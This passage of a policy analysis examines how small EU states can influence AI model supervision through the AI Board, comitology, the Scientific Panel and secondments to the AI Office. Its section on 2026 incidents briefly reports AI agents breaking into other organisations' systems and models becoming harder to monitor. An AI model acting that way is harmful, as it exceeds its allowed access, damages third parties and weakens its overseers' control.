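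The regulation is stricter about acts that protect human health or safety. The Commission cannot adopt these if the first vote produces no opinion. It is unclear whether this rule covers requirements for testing AI models. If it does, thirteen states could force the Commission to amend the draft or appeal, but if the appeal also produced no opinion, the Commission could still decide whether to adopt the act.

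The Commission has used this freedom in other fields. For years, member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorising genetically modified food and feed, both in committee and on appeal. A Commission report listed by Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation, covers twelve drafts on health and consumer policy that went to appeal in 2018. The appeal committee gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted eleven. These were disputed drafts, and most drafts never reach appeal.

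Small states have some practical advantages in the committee that they lack on the Board. Any state can propose amendments, and the Commission official in the chair must explain how they were handled. A single state can normally stop a written vote and have the committee meet, while on the Board this takes 14 states. Members usually receive drafts at least 14 days before a meeting, twice the notice they get on the Board. The Commission must keep a public register of drafts, voting results and final texts. An outsider could compare a draft with the final text to see what changed, though not necessarily who asked for the change.

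### What voting power leaves out

The main objection to power indices is that most influence comes before a vote. The AI Office drafts the Board's agenda, the Board tries to decide by consensus, and the Commission writes the text that the committee discusses. A state with a skilled tester may persuade everyone, and one without a tester may have nothing to propose even if it has more votes. Malta's index, however, is the same whether its delegate is a machine-learning researcher or an unprepared official.

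Defenders of the indices reply that the indices measure only what the voting rule contributes. Delegates seeking consensus also know who would win a vote if talks failed, so the rule can affect a decision even when nobody votes. Petróczy and Csató cite research in which power politics explained up to 90% of how the EU shared out its budget, although they accept that power politics may play a smaller role. They also describe newer models that account for the Commission's control of proposals by leaving out coalitions that are unlikely to form.

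That reply is more convincing for budgets than for AI tests. Governments know how much money they want, and the Council's decision is binding. On the Board, a delegate who loses an argument about test questions can threaten only an advisory vote. Expertise and control of the agenda should matter more there, and the indices measure neither. Later research on bargaining in the Council also tests whether states with more votes get more of what they want. Four older bodies of theory cover what the indices omit, and each makes a testable prediction.

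### Complaining without a way out

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond when an organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Voice includes failed attempts, so it is broader than a state's ability to change an evaluation. People complain less when leaving is easy, but their complaints are more effective when they could leave. Loyalty can keep them in the organisation long enough to try to change it.

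No state can leave the AI Office's supervision without leaving the EU. A large state can threaten something close to leaving, by building its own laboratory and publishing results that contradict the AI Office's, but Malta cannot. Hirschman's argument therefore predicts that small states will complain, since they have no alternative, but that the AI Office will concede more to states that can test models themselves. Several documented cases in which the AI Office changed a test because one small state objected would count against this prediction.

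Hirschman also noticed that competition can make things worse for those who stay. Nigeria's railways did not improve when lorries took away much of their business, because the customers who might have complained most effectively had left. Similarly, if Germany and France came to rely on their own laboratories and lost interest in the AI Office's work, Latvia could lose the allies best able to find the Office's mistakes.

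### Shelter and its price

Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, expects small states to be less troubled by dependence. In *Small States and Shelter Theory* (2019) and earlier work, he argues that small states need larger states or international organisations to shelter them. This shelter can be political, such as diplomatic or military backing; economic, such as emergency loans; or societal, meaning a flow of people and ideas that keeps a small society from falling behind. It helps a state reduce risks before a crisis, cope during one and recover afterwards. In return, the state gives up some freedom of action, because whoever provides the shelter gains influence over it.

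Iceland's banking collapse in 2008 is one of Thorhallsson's main cases. The country's banks had outgrown the state's ability to rescue them, and because Iceland was outside the EU, it had to look for help elsewhere. A dangerous AI model could similarly overwhelm a small authority by causing a problem too large or too technical for its staff.

If Thorhallsson is right, small states should support strong powers for the AI Office, seldom contest its findings and gain most from it in an emergency. It would count against his theory if small states campaigned to return enforcement to national authorities, or if one asked for help during an incident and got none. Small states' silence on the Board would be weak evidence for or against the theory.

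The theory also applies where no regional body can supervise AI models. It predicts that a small African or Southeast Asian state would turn to a large power, a foreign testing institute or the AI companies themselves for shelter. The state would probably have less say over the terms than Malta has in the EU.

### Few staff and short lists

Diana Panke's *Small States in the European Union* (2010) examines how small members negotiate with fewer votes, smaller budgets and fewer officials than large ones. A small ministry cannot prepare a position on everything. Panke found that small states can partly make up for these disadvantages by setting priorities, forming coalitions and building contacts with the Commission before it has settled its position. Persuasion suits them better than hard bargaining because a good technical argument does not depend on the number of votes behind it. But small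 states differ widely in how active they are, so size alone does not make a state passive.

Panke's account predicts that small states will stay silent on most questions of AI supervision and intervene on a few, with careful preparation and often with partners. Latvia, for example, might ignore most of the Board's papers but present 200 chatbot transcripts showing that a model's safeguards fail in Latvian, with Estonia and Lithuania ready to support it. The account does not fit if small states comment a little on every subject, or if their well-prepared cases fail as often as their casual ones.

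On Panke's view, those transcripts could persuade the AI Office if they are good evidence, even though Latvia has no laboratory. Hirschman's argument suggests that Latvia is less likely to succeed unless someone else could embarrass the office by repeating the test.

### Twenty-seven principals and one agent

Principal-agent theory describes what happens when a principal, such as a government, hands a task to a better-informed agent, such as the European Commission. The principal saves effort and gains expertise, but the agent can use what it alone knows to follow its own goals. Mark Pollack's *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997) applies this theory to the EU and argues that the Commission has more freedom when governments disagree with each other, cannot easily overrule it and know less than it does.

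AI supervision seems to meet all three conditions. Governments differ over how strictly to regulate AI, only a large majority can stop a draft on appeal, and the AI Office does not have to share its transcripts. The theory therefore predicts that the AI Office will have wide discretion, especially over individual tests, where the states have no binding vote.

Monitoring costs money as well. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for a legislature to watch government agencies. It can carry out regular inspections of its own, which they called police patrols, or rely on complaints from people the agency has affected, which they called fire alarms. Small states lack the staff to inspect AI tests routinely, but they can respond to alarms from companies, researchers or the Scientific Panel. This suggests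 that when a small state successfully challenges the AI Office, an outsider will usually have raised the problem first. A small authority that regularly found errors through its own checks would contradict this prediction.

Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that governments sometimes delegate because they want to prevent themselves from interfering later. In that case, an AI Office that ignores Malta may be doing what the states intended. Small states could prefer this, since an office that Malta cannot sway may also be harder for Germany to sway. The AI Office's refusal of small states' requests would then be weak evidence that size matters, unless it also accepted similar requests from large states.

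## What the AI Board has done since September 2024

The AI Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. Its rules require two meetings a year, but it held four in both 2025 and 2026. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's page on the Board. "Planned" marks subjects that officials or the press announced before a meeting.

| Date | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
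| 10 September 2024 | Commission as host | rules of procedure, use of AI in Europe, first steps under the Act |
| 10 December 2024 | Hungary | progress on the Code of Practice, AI literacy, national supervision |
| 24 March 2025 | Poland | third draft of the Code of Practice, AI safety briefing, national supervision |
| 30 June 2025 | Poland | planned: technical standards, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan |
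| 24 October 2025 | Denmark | AI in industry, national implementation, reform of the Board |
| 4 December 2025 | Denmark | planned: a longer life for the rotating chair |
| 20 March 2026 | Cyprus | draft code on labelling AI-generated content, changes to the AI Act |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyprus | final labelling code, the new Scientific Panel, national authorities |
| 17 September 2026 | Ireland | the most capable models, recent incidents, enforcement, cybersecurity |
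| 18 November 2026 | Ireland | AI capabilities and incidents, new rules of procedure |

General-purpose models came up in at least four of the Board's ten meetings. In December 2024 and March 2025, the Board discussed the voluntary Code of Practice for companies that provide these models. In September and November 2026, the Commission briefed the states on the newest models and what had gone wrong with them.

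In between, the Board seems to have spent most of its time on other things. In October 2025 it discussed how to get European industry to use AI and what help governments needed to apply the Act, according to ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) and Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* cover the two meetings under Cyprus. Neither mentions any discussion of how the AI Office would test models. Yet the Commission adopted its rules on evaluations in July 2026, a few weeks after the second meeting, and advising on such drafts is one of the Board's tasks. Governments may have saved their comments for the committee, where their votes bind the Commission. The subject may also have come up in March, among the "other updates" that the Commission's summary does not name.

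The Commission's page lists six documents that the Board has endorsed. Three deal with technical standards, one with medical devices and one with the labelling of AI-generated content. The sixth, the assessment of the Code of Practice, is the only one mainly about general-purpose models.

### A day in March 2025

The minutes of the third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list delegates from 26 member states, including all seven small states but not Romania. They met in Brussels from 10:00 to 16:45. Three minutes from each delegation would have taken 78 minutes per subject, so there was not enough time for every delegation to speak that long on each of the more than six subjects on the agenda.

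The officials who attend Board meetings often don't supervise AI at home. An attendance list from an early meeting, in the European Commission's register, shows that ministries represented Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta and Slovenia, while Spain sent both its AI supervision agency and its diplomats in Brussels. A ministry official can speak for the whole government. But Luxembourg's only data scientist on AI supervision works at the CNPD, so the ministry would have to send a technical paper there and get an answer within the seven days the rules allow.

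In March 2025, members complained of limited resources and difficulty finding technical experts. They also made several requests, and the minutes record what the AI Office or the Board promised in reply.

| What members asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Guidance on the bodies that certify high-risk products | the AI Office agreed to work on it |
| A more coordinated approach to penalties | the AI Office agreed to work on guidance |
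| More attention to technical standards | a separate item at the next meeting |
| More consultation of member states, with longer deadlines | two online briefings in April, but no promise of longer deadlines |
| Closer collaboration on AI safety | no next step in the minutes |
| A review of the Board's own rules | a new sub-group, set up the same day |
| More detail in the minutes | a member's position goes on record if the member asks for this while speaking |

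States did fairly well when they asked for help with their own duties, such as certifying products and setting fines. They got less help with models. The AI Office's safety team gave a technical briefing, and members asked questions and showed "keen interest" in working more closely with the team, but the minutes record nothing further on this item. Closer work could still have gone on in the Board's sub-group on general-purpose models, which the minutes call the GPAI Steering Group.

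The scarcity of experts was still a complaint eighteen months later. In September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), the Board discussed a scheme to lend staff from market surveillance authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks the AI systems that EU institutions use. A Maltese official could learn a lot there about supervising AI products, but probably not much about testing a new model from OpenAI.

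Sub-groups also take up staff time. In a July 2025 letter, the AI Office asked every state to name a representative and a substitute for each of two more sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for the authorities that approve certifiers (European Commission, *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups*, 2025). Two months later it wrote again about a sub-group on transparency. Malta had to fill as many seats in these sub-groups as Germany did.

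Minutes like these are weak evidence about small states in particular. They refer to "several members" or "one representative" and almost never name a country, so readers cannot tell how often Latvia, for example, spoke, or whether it spoke at all. The AI Office drafts the minutes, members have seven days after receiving them to object, and the AI Office may black out confidential passages before publication. The minutes also do not record contacts outside the meetings. If a Slovenian official phones the AI Office before a draft exists and influences the wording of a paragraph, Slovenia has no need to criticise that paragraph in the meeting, and the minutes will not show its influence. Panke's research suggests that small states do some of their most effective work through such early contacts.

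Small states sometimes appear by name. At the second meeting, Malta, Slovenia and Finland presented their approaches to national supervision, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting AI Board*. Two of the seven small states were therefore visible early on, though as examples of how to organise a national authority.

### Twenty-two days for the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice was the states' first real chance to affect how anyone tests models. It leaves the testing to the companies. A company that signs its safety chapter must test its most capable models for systemic risks, for instance by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* adds that the tests must be reproducible and that the company must use the results to decide whether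 a risk is acceptable. A government that wanted companies to test in Latvian or Maltese had good reason to raise this while the code was still a draft.

Thirteen independent experts, not the member states, wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by the Maltese regulator, IDPC. The AI Office chose the experts. They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also met the states' representatives on the Board, which gave governments a better chance to be heard than most survey respondents had.

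The Board discussed the third draft in March 2025, and members welcomed the changes since the previous version. The AI Office then arranged a 3 April online briefing for the Board and its sub-group on general-purpose models. At that point, states could still ask the experts to change the text. Comparing the published drafts does not reveal which changes came from governments, let alone from those of small states.

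The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. A briefing that August by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the deadline had passed. The final version came out on 10 July (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Board declared it adequate on 1 August.

The Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the states probably voted in writing. The Board's rules require at least 14 days for comments and five working days for the vote, so a procedure that began on 10 July would have ended on 31 July at the earliest. The Board therefore had time to follow its full procedure during the summer holidays, with one day to spare.

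By then the states could change almost nothing. The experts had finished the code, and the Board's job was to judge whether it covered the duties in the Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August, so a refusal on 1 August would have left companies without an approved code the day before they needed one. A government with doubts about one chapter therefore had a strong reason to accept the whole text and ask for improvements later, and the Commission's own opinion allowed for later changes.

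Nobody outside the process can say whether any state dissented, because the Commission announced that it and the Board had jointly confirmed the code but gave no vote count. If the vote was in writing, 14 states were enough and silence counted as agreement. The published result would then be the same if all 27 governments had read and approved the code, or if 13 had objected and several others had not replied.

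The states had a better chance to comment on the second code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The second draft, which the Board discussed in March 2026, already included contributions that governments had sent in through the Board. Members reviewed the final version on 11 June, four weeks before the Board's assessment of 9 July. That is close to what several of them had asked for a year earlier. They may have persuaded the AI Office, or the second code may have been less delayed than the first. The states have not yet had a comparable chance to comment on a revised code for models.

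### Who gets to chair

In September 2024, member states made significant changes to the AI Board's draft rules of procedure to reduce the Commission's control over the Board, according to *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure* (Bertuzzi, 2024). They could not agree on who should chair it. Euronews (2024) reported that the chair would follow the rotating presidency of the Council until the end of 2025, while the states looked for a more stable arrangement. Hungary chaired for the last three weeks of 2024, and Poland and Denmark then chaired for six months each.

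In March 2025, the Board set up a sub-group to review the rules after one representative, whom the minutes don't name, proposed it. By October, Austria was openly leading the push for changes. It wanted an elected chair, a clearer definition of the AI Office's role, new procedures for meetings and decisions, and a different relationship between the Board and its working groups. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*, wrote that the plan could significantly reduce the Commission's influence but that other states' support for the plan was unclear.

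In early November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that the states were heading for a staged reform but still had to decide how long a chair should serve and how often the same person could be re-elected. An election in December seemed possible. Three weeks later the plan had stalled because governments could not agree on how to change the rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, expected the rotation to continue until June 2026, with Cyprus in the chair.

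Cyprus chaired both meetings in the first half of 2026 and Ireland took over in July, so the rotation continued past that date as well. The current chair is Jean Carberry, whom *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names in an account of a meeting in November.

On 18 November 2026, more than ten months after its own deadline, the Board endorsed the reform. Under the new rules of procedure, the states elect a chair for two years. The next meeting, in early March 2027, will be the first under these rules, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

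Austria got the elected chair it had proposed, but it is less clear how much influence the Commission lost. The Commission's summary describes the change of chair but not what happened to Austria's other proposals. Some of the AI Office's influence could not be negotiated, because the AI Act makes the office the Board's secretariat and has it prepare the agenda. Austria, with about nine million residents, is also not a small state in the sense used here. The episode suggests that governments can change the Board's rules when enough of them agree, but it is weaker evidence that a small state such as Malta or Estonia can.

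The seven small states had some influence in this dispute. Changing the rules takes two-thirds of the members, or 18 states, so any ten could have stopped the reform, and the seven would have needed only three partners.

It is debatable whether small states gain from the result. Rotation guarantees every state a turn as chair, however small its ministry, and an election does not. Cyprus has had its turn, and Lithuania would have been next, since it takes over the Council presidency in January 2027. A full rotation takes thirteen and a half years and would have let all 27 states chair once. Two-year terms leave room for about seven chairs in that time.

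On the other hand, a turn as chair has been of rather little value. At the current pace, a six-month chair runs two meetings and then hands over, just as the work becomes familiar. A two-year chair would run about eight, and could make more use of the chair's say over the agenda, the minutes and extra meetings. If each state has one vote in the election, as it has for opinions, the seven small states have a quarter of the votes, and an able official from Estonia or Luxembourg could win. One good chair from a small state might do more for the other small states than several short turns.

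The Cypriot chairmanship is hard to judge because Cyprus was also Council president and was brokering the Digital Omnibus in that role. In March 2026 it told the Board that the Council had agreed its negotiating position a week earlier. The Omnibus settled whether the AI Office had to act on national requests or could choose whether to. This mattered more to small authorities than anything else on the Board's agenda that spring, and Cyprus influenced it through the Council.

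### Mythos, runaway agents and the next investigation

In 2026 the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a series of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic released them to a limited number of approved organisations. Any government would want to know what such a model could do to the systems its tax office or hospitals use, and small states had no obvious way to find out on their own.

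A Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU was able to do the job. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen replied that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. But the office could not yet compel a company to give it access to a model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It gained that power in August. In the meantime, Anthropic offered such access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

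Following the offer, ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Brussels had been negotiating for access, and ENISA was already testing the model when the news came out, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Pooling clearly helped here, since even the Commission had to wait and negotiate, and a ministry in Nicosia would hardly have done better alone.

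It is much less clear that this access gave the states a say. A week after the news, on 17 September, the Commission briefed the Board on the abilities of the newest models and on its plans for facilities to test their hacking skills. The Watcher Post's account of the meeting mentions no results from ENISA's tests. Every member state has a seat on ENISA's management board, so some governments may have learned more that way. But the AI Office has to consult the Board only on formal evaluations, so it has no such duty when a company grants access voluntarily.

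The incidents raised a similar problem. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Virkkunen warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Knowing where incidents had effects matters a great deal to a small state, and months after the first ones the Commission was still asking the companies for this information. If an incident had affected a server in Riga without its owner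 noticing, Latvia would depend on the company to admit it and on the Commission to pass it on.

The Board heard about incidents in both September and November. Two days before the November meeting, the AI Office gave a presentation to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, campaign groups and other outsiders. According to Uuk, the presentation covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission's summary of the Board meeting lists the same three subjects, plus industrial uses. The published summaries suggest that governments got much the same briefing as the forum, though Board members are bound to secrecy and may have heard details that the forum did not.

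Companies that signed the Code of Practice also have their own taskforce with the AI Office. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how information on a model's behaviour in real use could complement tests before release. The AI Office has good reasons to consult the companies, since they run the tests. The states have a sub-group where they could hold the same discussion, but its work is less visible to outsiders.

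The questions to the companies may soon lead to formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open them into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Uuk also describes an earlier open letter to the European Council, in which campaign groups asked national leaders to press the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or a ban from the market. The groups also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their own tests.

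The Commission can send questions and open an investigation without consulting the Board, but the AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model. The Board next meets in March, so an earlier evaluation would require an extra meeting or a written consultation.

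## Who the experts are: counts of nationals and surveys of seconded officials

The AI Board's delegates meet only about four times a year. The AI Office's staff plan and run the evaluations, with help from outside experts and sometimes from seconded national officials. If a Slovenian tester is present when the office chooses its test questions, Slovenia may not have to argue on the Board for prompts in Slovenian.

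### Eight experts out of sixty

The European Commission lists all sixty members of the Scientific Panel with their nationalities. Forty-seven are nationals of EU states, one is from Norway, one is from Iceland, and the other eleven are from countries such as Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

| Experts per state | EU member states | Experts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
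| 2 | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| 1 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 14 |

The seven small states have eight experts on the panel, two from Lithuania and one from each of the others. They make up 17% of the panel's EU nationals, while their states have 2.3% of the EU's residents. Malta has one expert for about 0.6 million people and Germany has three for about 84 million, so Malta has more than 45 times as many per head. But Germany's three experts can cover more subjects than Malta's one. If the Maltese member resigned, the Commission would have to aim for geographical balance in choosing a replacement, but it could pick someone from another country.

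This pattern follows from the selection rule. The European Commission had to appoint one to three nationals of each EU state, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if qualified people applied and the panel still covered the necessary fields. Liechtenstein has no member. Nationals of these thirty countries had to fill at least 48 of the 60 seats, and they hold 49. The Commission also had to prefer the candidate from the underrepresented gender when two were equally qualified. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

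The upper limit may help small states as much as the guaranteed seat does. AI research is concentrated in a few places, so if the Commission had chosen on CVs alone, it could easily have filled half the panel with experts from four or five countries.

The table counts each expert equally, but nationality is only a rough guide to what an expert knows about a country. Latvia's member, Anastasija Nikiforova, has worked at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and Luxembourg's, Michèle Finck, has been a professor at Tübingen in Germany. Slovenia's member, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, by contrast, is a former minister for digital transformation and presumably knows most of the people in Ljubljana who deal with AI.

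### What the panel's votes can do

A qualified alert needs 31 votes, and a request for a company's information about a model needs 20. Eight experts come from the small states and fifteen from the five largest (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), so neither group could reach either threshold alone.

These numbers matter less than they would on the Board, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and don't vote for their countries. They cannot take instructions from anyone or send a substitute, and they cannot have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. Confidentiality rules would stop Malta's expert from passing a company's documents to the Maltese government.

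A small state can still benefit from having a national on the panel. The panel helps the AI Office develop methods for evaluating models, and an expert who uses chatbots in Estonian every day is more likely than a colleague from Madrid to notice that a safeguard fails in that language. The expert can raise the problem while the method is still being drafted, without needing any votes.

Hearings are another fairly easy way to gain influence. If three members ask, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The Estonian expert, the Latvian expert and one of the two Lithuanians could together request a hearing on how models behave in small languages. The AI Office would not have to act on the conclusions, but governments could cite them in the Board's discussions.

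The Commission has more control over the panel's daily work. It chooses which members carry out each task, after consulting the chair, and pays them for tasks the AI Office has requested. The rules provide no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, so some of what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire alarms would depend on unpaid work. For example, a university lecturer in Riga who suspected a dangerous flaw might have to collect the evidence in the evenings and then persuade thirty colleagues.

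The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is Irish, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who is Belgian, as vice-chair, and the Commission formally appoints both. The Commission consults the chair before assigning tasks, so the chair has more influence than a single vote gives, yet the members did not choose someone from a large state for the post. One nomination is too little to show that size doesn't matter among experts, but a national group of at most three members could hardly have decided it alone.

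On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Commission has announced the meeting's subjects but not its conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts' views shaped what governments heard at the Board in November.

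### An office that finds it hard to hire

In May 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 it had just over 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen's figure of more than 140 in mid-2026 suggests that the office took about two years to reach its announced starting size. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the more than 40 people in its safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

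The AI Office is now growing faster. In November 2025 it planned to hire another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies when enforcement began the following summer. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 more contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. The jobs include testing models for dangerous abilities and investigating companies. If both the 38 staff and the 40 contract posts are filled and nobody leaves, the office will have about 220 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

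Transformer, a news site about AI, gave several reasons for the slow start. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are good in most fields, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser. At least two of its staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year.

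The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, while the UK institute accepts almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs. The Scientific Panel partly makes up for the AI Office's restriction, because an American without EU citizenship can sit on the panel and the Commission can appoint panel members to run evaluations.

There was also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which Transformer reported slowed hiring and shrank the pool of candidates. András Baneth, a consultant who knows EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required this balance and suspected an unspoken political wish instead. The European Commission's July 2026 advertisement for a legal officer, *Make a difference* (2026), is consistent with his view. It encourages applications from fourteen countries with too few nationals on the Commission's staff, including Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta, but reserves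 no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands are also listed, while Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia are not, so small size does not explain which countries are underrepresented.

Small states have reasons both to support and to oppose this pressure. An office with staff from only five countries would probably overlook problems in the other 22. But if seeking national balance delays the appointment of a good tester, Malta loses more than Germany, because Malta is less likely to find the office's mistakes itself. A competent office with no Maltese staff is probably better for Malta than a weaker one with two.

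There is no public figure for the number of Estonians or Maltese in the AI Office. The European Commission's quarterly bulletins break down staff nationality by directorate-general (the equivalent of a ministry), according to its *Commission staff* page. The AI Office is only one part of DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy.

A small state can also lose an expert to an ordinary job at the AI Office, a loss that secondment is meant to avoid. Contract posts there last one year at first and up to six in total. If a tester leaves the Malta Digital Innovation Authority for one of them, Malta saves a salary but loses a specialist it will struggle to replace and has no right to call back.

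### How a secondment works

A seconded national expert is a national official who works temporarily for the Commission while their home employer keeps paying their salary. The *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* sets out the main rules and still governs the AI Office's secondments. An official in Tallinn who wanted to spend two years testing models in Brussels would go through the following steps.

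1. The Commission sends its vacancies to each state's permanent representation, which is its embassy to the EU. In a 2026 letter, the European Commission (2026) asked the representations to pass the notices on to the relevant ministries.
2. The official needs at least three years of suitable experience and a year with the current employer, which should normally be a ministry or another part of the public administration. Regulatory agencies and universities need special permission.
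3. The permanent representation forwards the application. The Commission ignores applications that arrive directly, so the Estonian government decides whom to put forward and the Commission decides whom to take.
4. The two sides exchange letters that fix the length and terms of the secondment. The first period lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can bring the total to four years, or exceptionally six.
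5. The Estonian employer goes on paying the salary and social security. The Commission adds a living allowance unless the post is "cost-free", in which case it pays only for expenses that arise from the work.

The special permission in the second step could matter for AI because, in Malta and Luxembourg, many of the officials who know most about it work for a separate authority rather than a ministry. The Commission can make exceptions, and has good reason to when specialists are scarce, but a ministry's policy officer may still find it easier to apply than an authority's tester.

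An Estonian expert seconded to the Commission may not seek or take instructions from the Estonian government. The expert can help to draft a test or analyse its results, but the Commission has to approve the work. Seconded experts cannot manage a unit, even when its head is absent, and normally attend outside meetings only as part of a Commission delegation or as observers. The employer and the Commission must also rule out conflicts of interest, which could keep an Estonian expert off a case that the Estonian authority had asked the AI Office to open.

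The 2008 rules require the Commission to ensure geographical balance when it plans secondments and to correct any serious imbalance. They do not guarantee each state a place, whereas the panel's rules nearly do.

### Few posts to apply for

Secondments to the AI Office can involve supervisory work. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) advertised one such post in the office's first year, with an initial term of only one year. The expert could help supervise general-purpose models, join teams investigating possible breaches and contribute to joint investigations with member states.

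The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) advertised a later post in the unit that promotes the use of AI in industry and public services. The holder would be a contact point for member states and prepare material for the AI Board and its sub-group on innovation, but would not test models. An official from a small state could learn there how the Board's papers are produced. The Commission had already advertised the same post with a November 2025 deadline, so it may have had trouble filling it.

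Secondments to the AI Office look scarce in 2026. The European Commission (2026) circulated lists of secondments in February, April, May and July. Each included work on online platforms at DG CONNECT, but none included a post in the AI Office. The office may have advertised in other months or filled places without a new notice, but it has announced dozens of contract jobs for AI enforcement over the same period, so it seems to be growing mainly by hiring its own staff.

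Other departments rely more heavily on national officials. Seconded experts make up about 10% of staff in sensitive areas such as home affairs, financial services and tax, according to *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*, a Brussels Times article on the EU auditors' findings. The same share of the AI Office would be about fourteen people, so even if the Commission spread the places evenly, only about half the member states would have one at any time.

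### What it costs to lend one expert in ten

Suppose an Estonian authority with ten AI specialists lends one to the AI Office for two years. The authority pays €60,000 a year for each specialist, including social security. That figure is assumed, but the allowances below use actual EU rates.

The Commission's daily allowance for seconded national experts (SNEs) is €180.65 from January 2026, according to *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs* (2026), a notice from Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency. The Commission pays it seven days a week, which comes to about €131,900 over two years. It also pays a monthly supplement based on distance. For someone who moves to Brussels from more than 1,300 km away, such as from Tallinn, the supplement was €816.96 in 2025, according to the European Environment Agency's table *National expert allowances 2025* (2025). That adds about €19,600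 over the same period.

| Over two years | Post with allowances | Cost-free post |
|---|---|---|
| Salary that the authority keeps paying | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Living costs in Brussels | about €151,000, paid by the Commission | about €151,000, if the authority matches the allowance |
| A replacement in Tallinn | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Total for the authority | €240,000 | about €391,000 |

The authority would have paid the first €120,000 anyway, so its extra spending is €120,000 in one case and about €271,000 in the other. If it hires no replacement, a post with allowances costs hardly any extra money, but the authority loses a tenth of its specialists' working time. An authority with a hundred specialists would lose 1%. Luxembourg's CNPD might be lending the only data scientist in its AI division.

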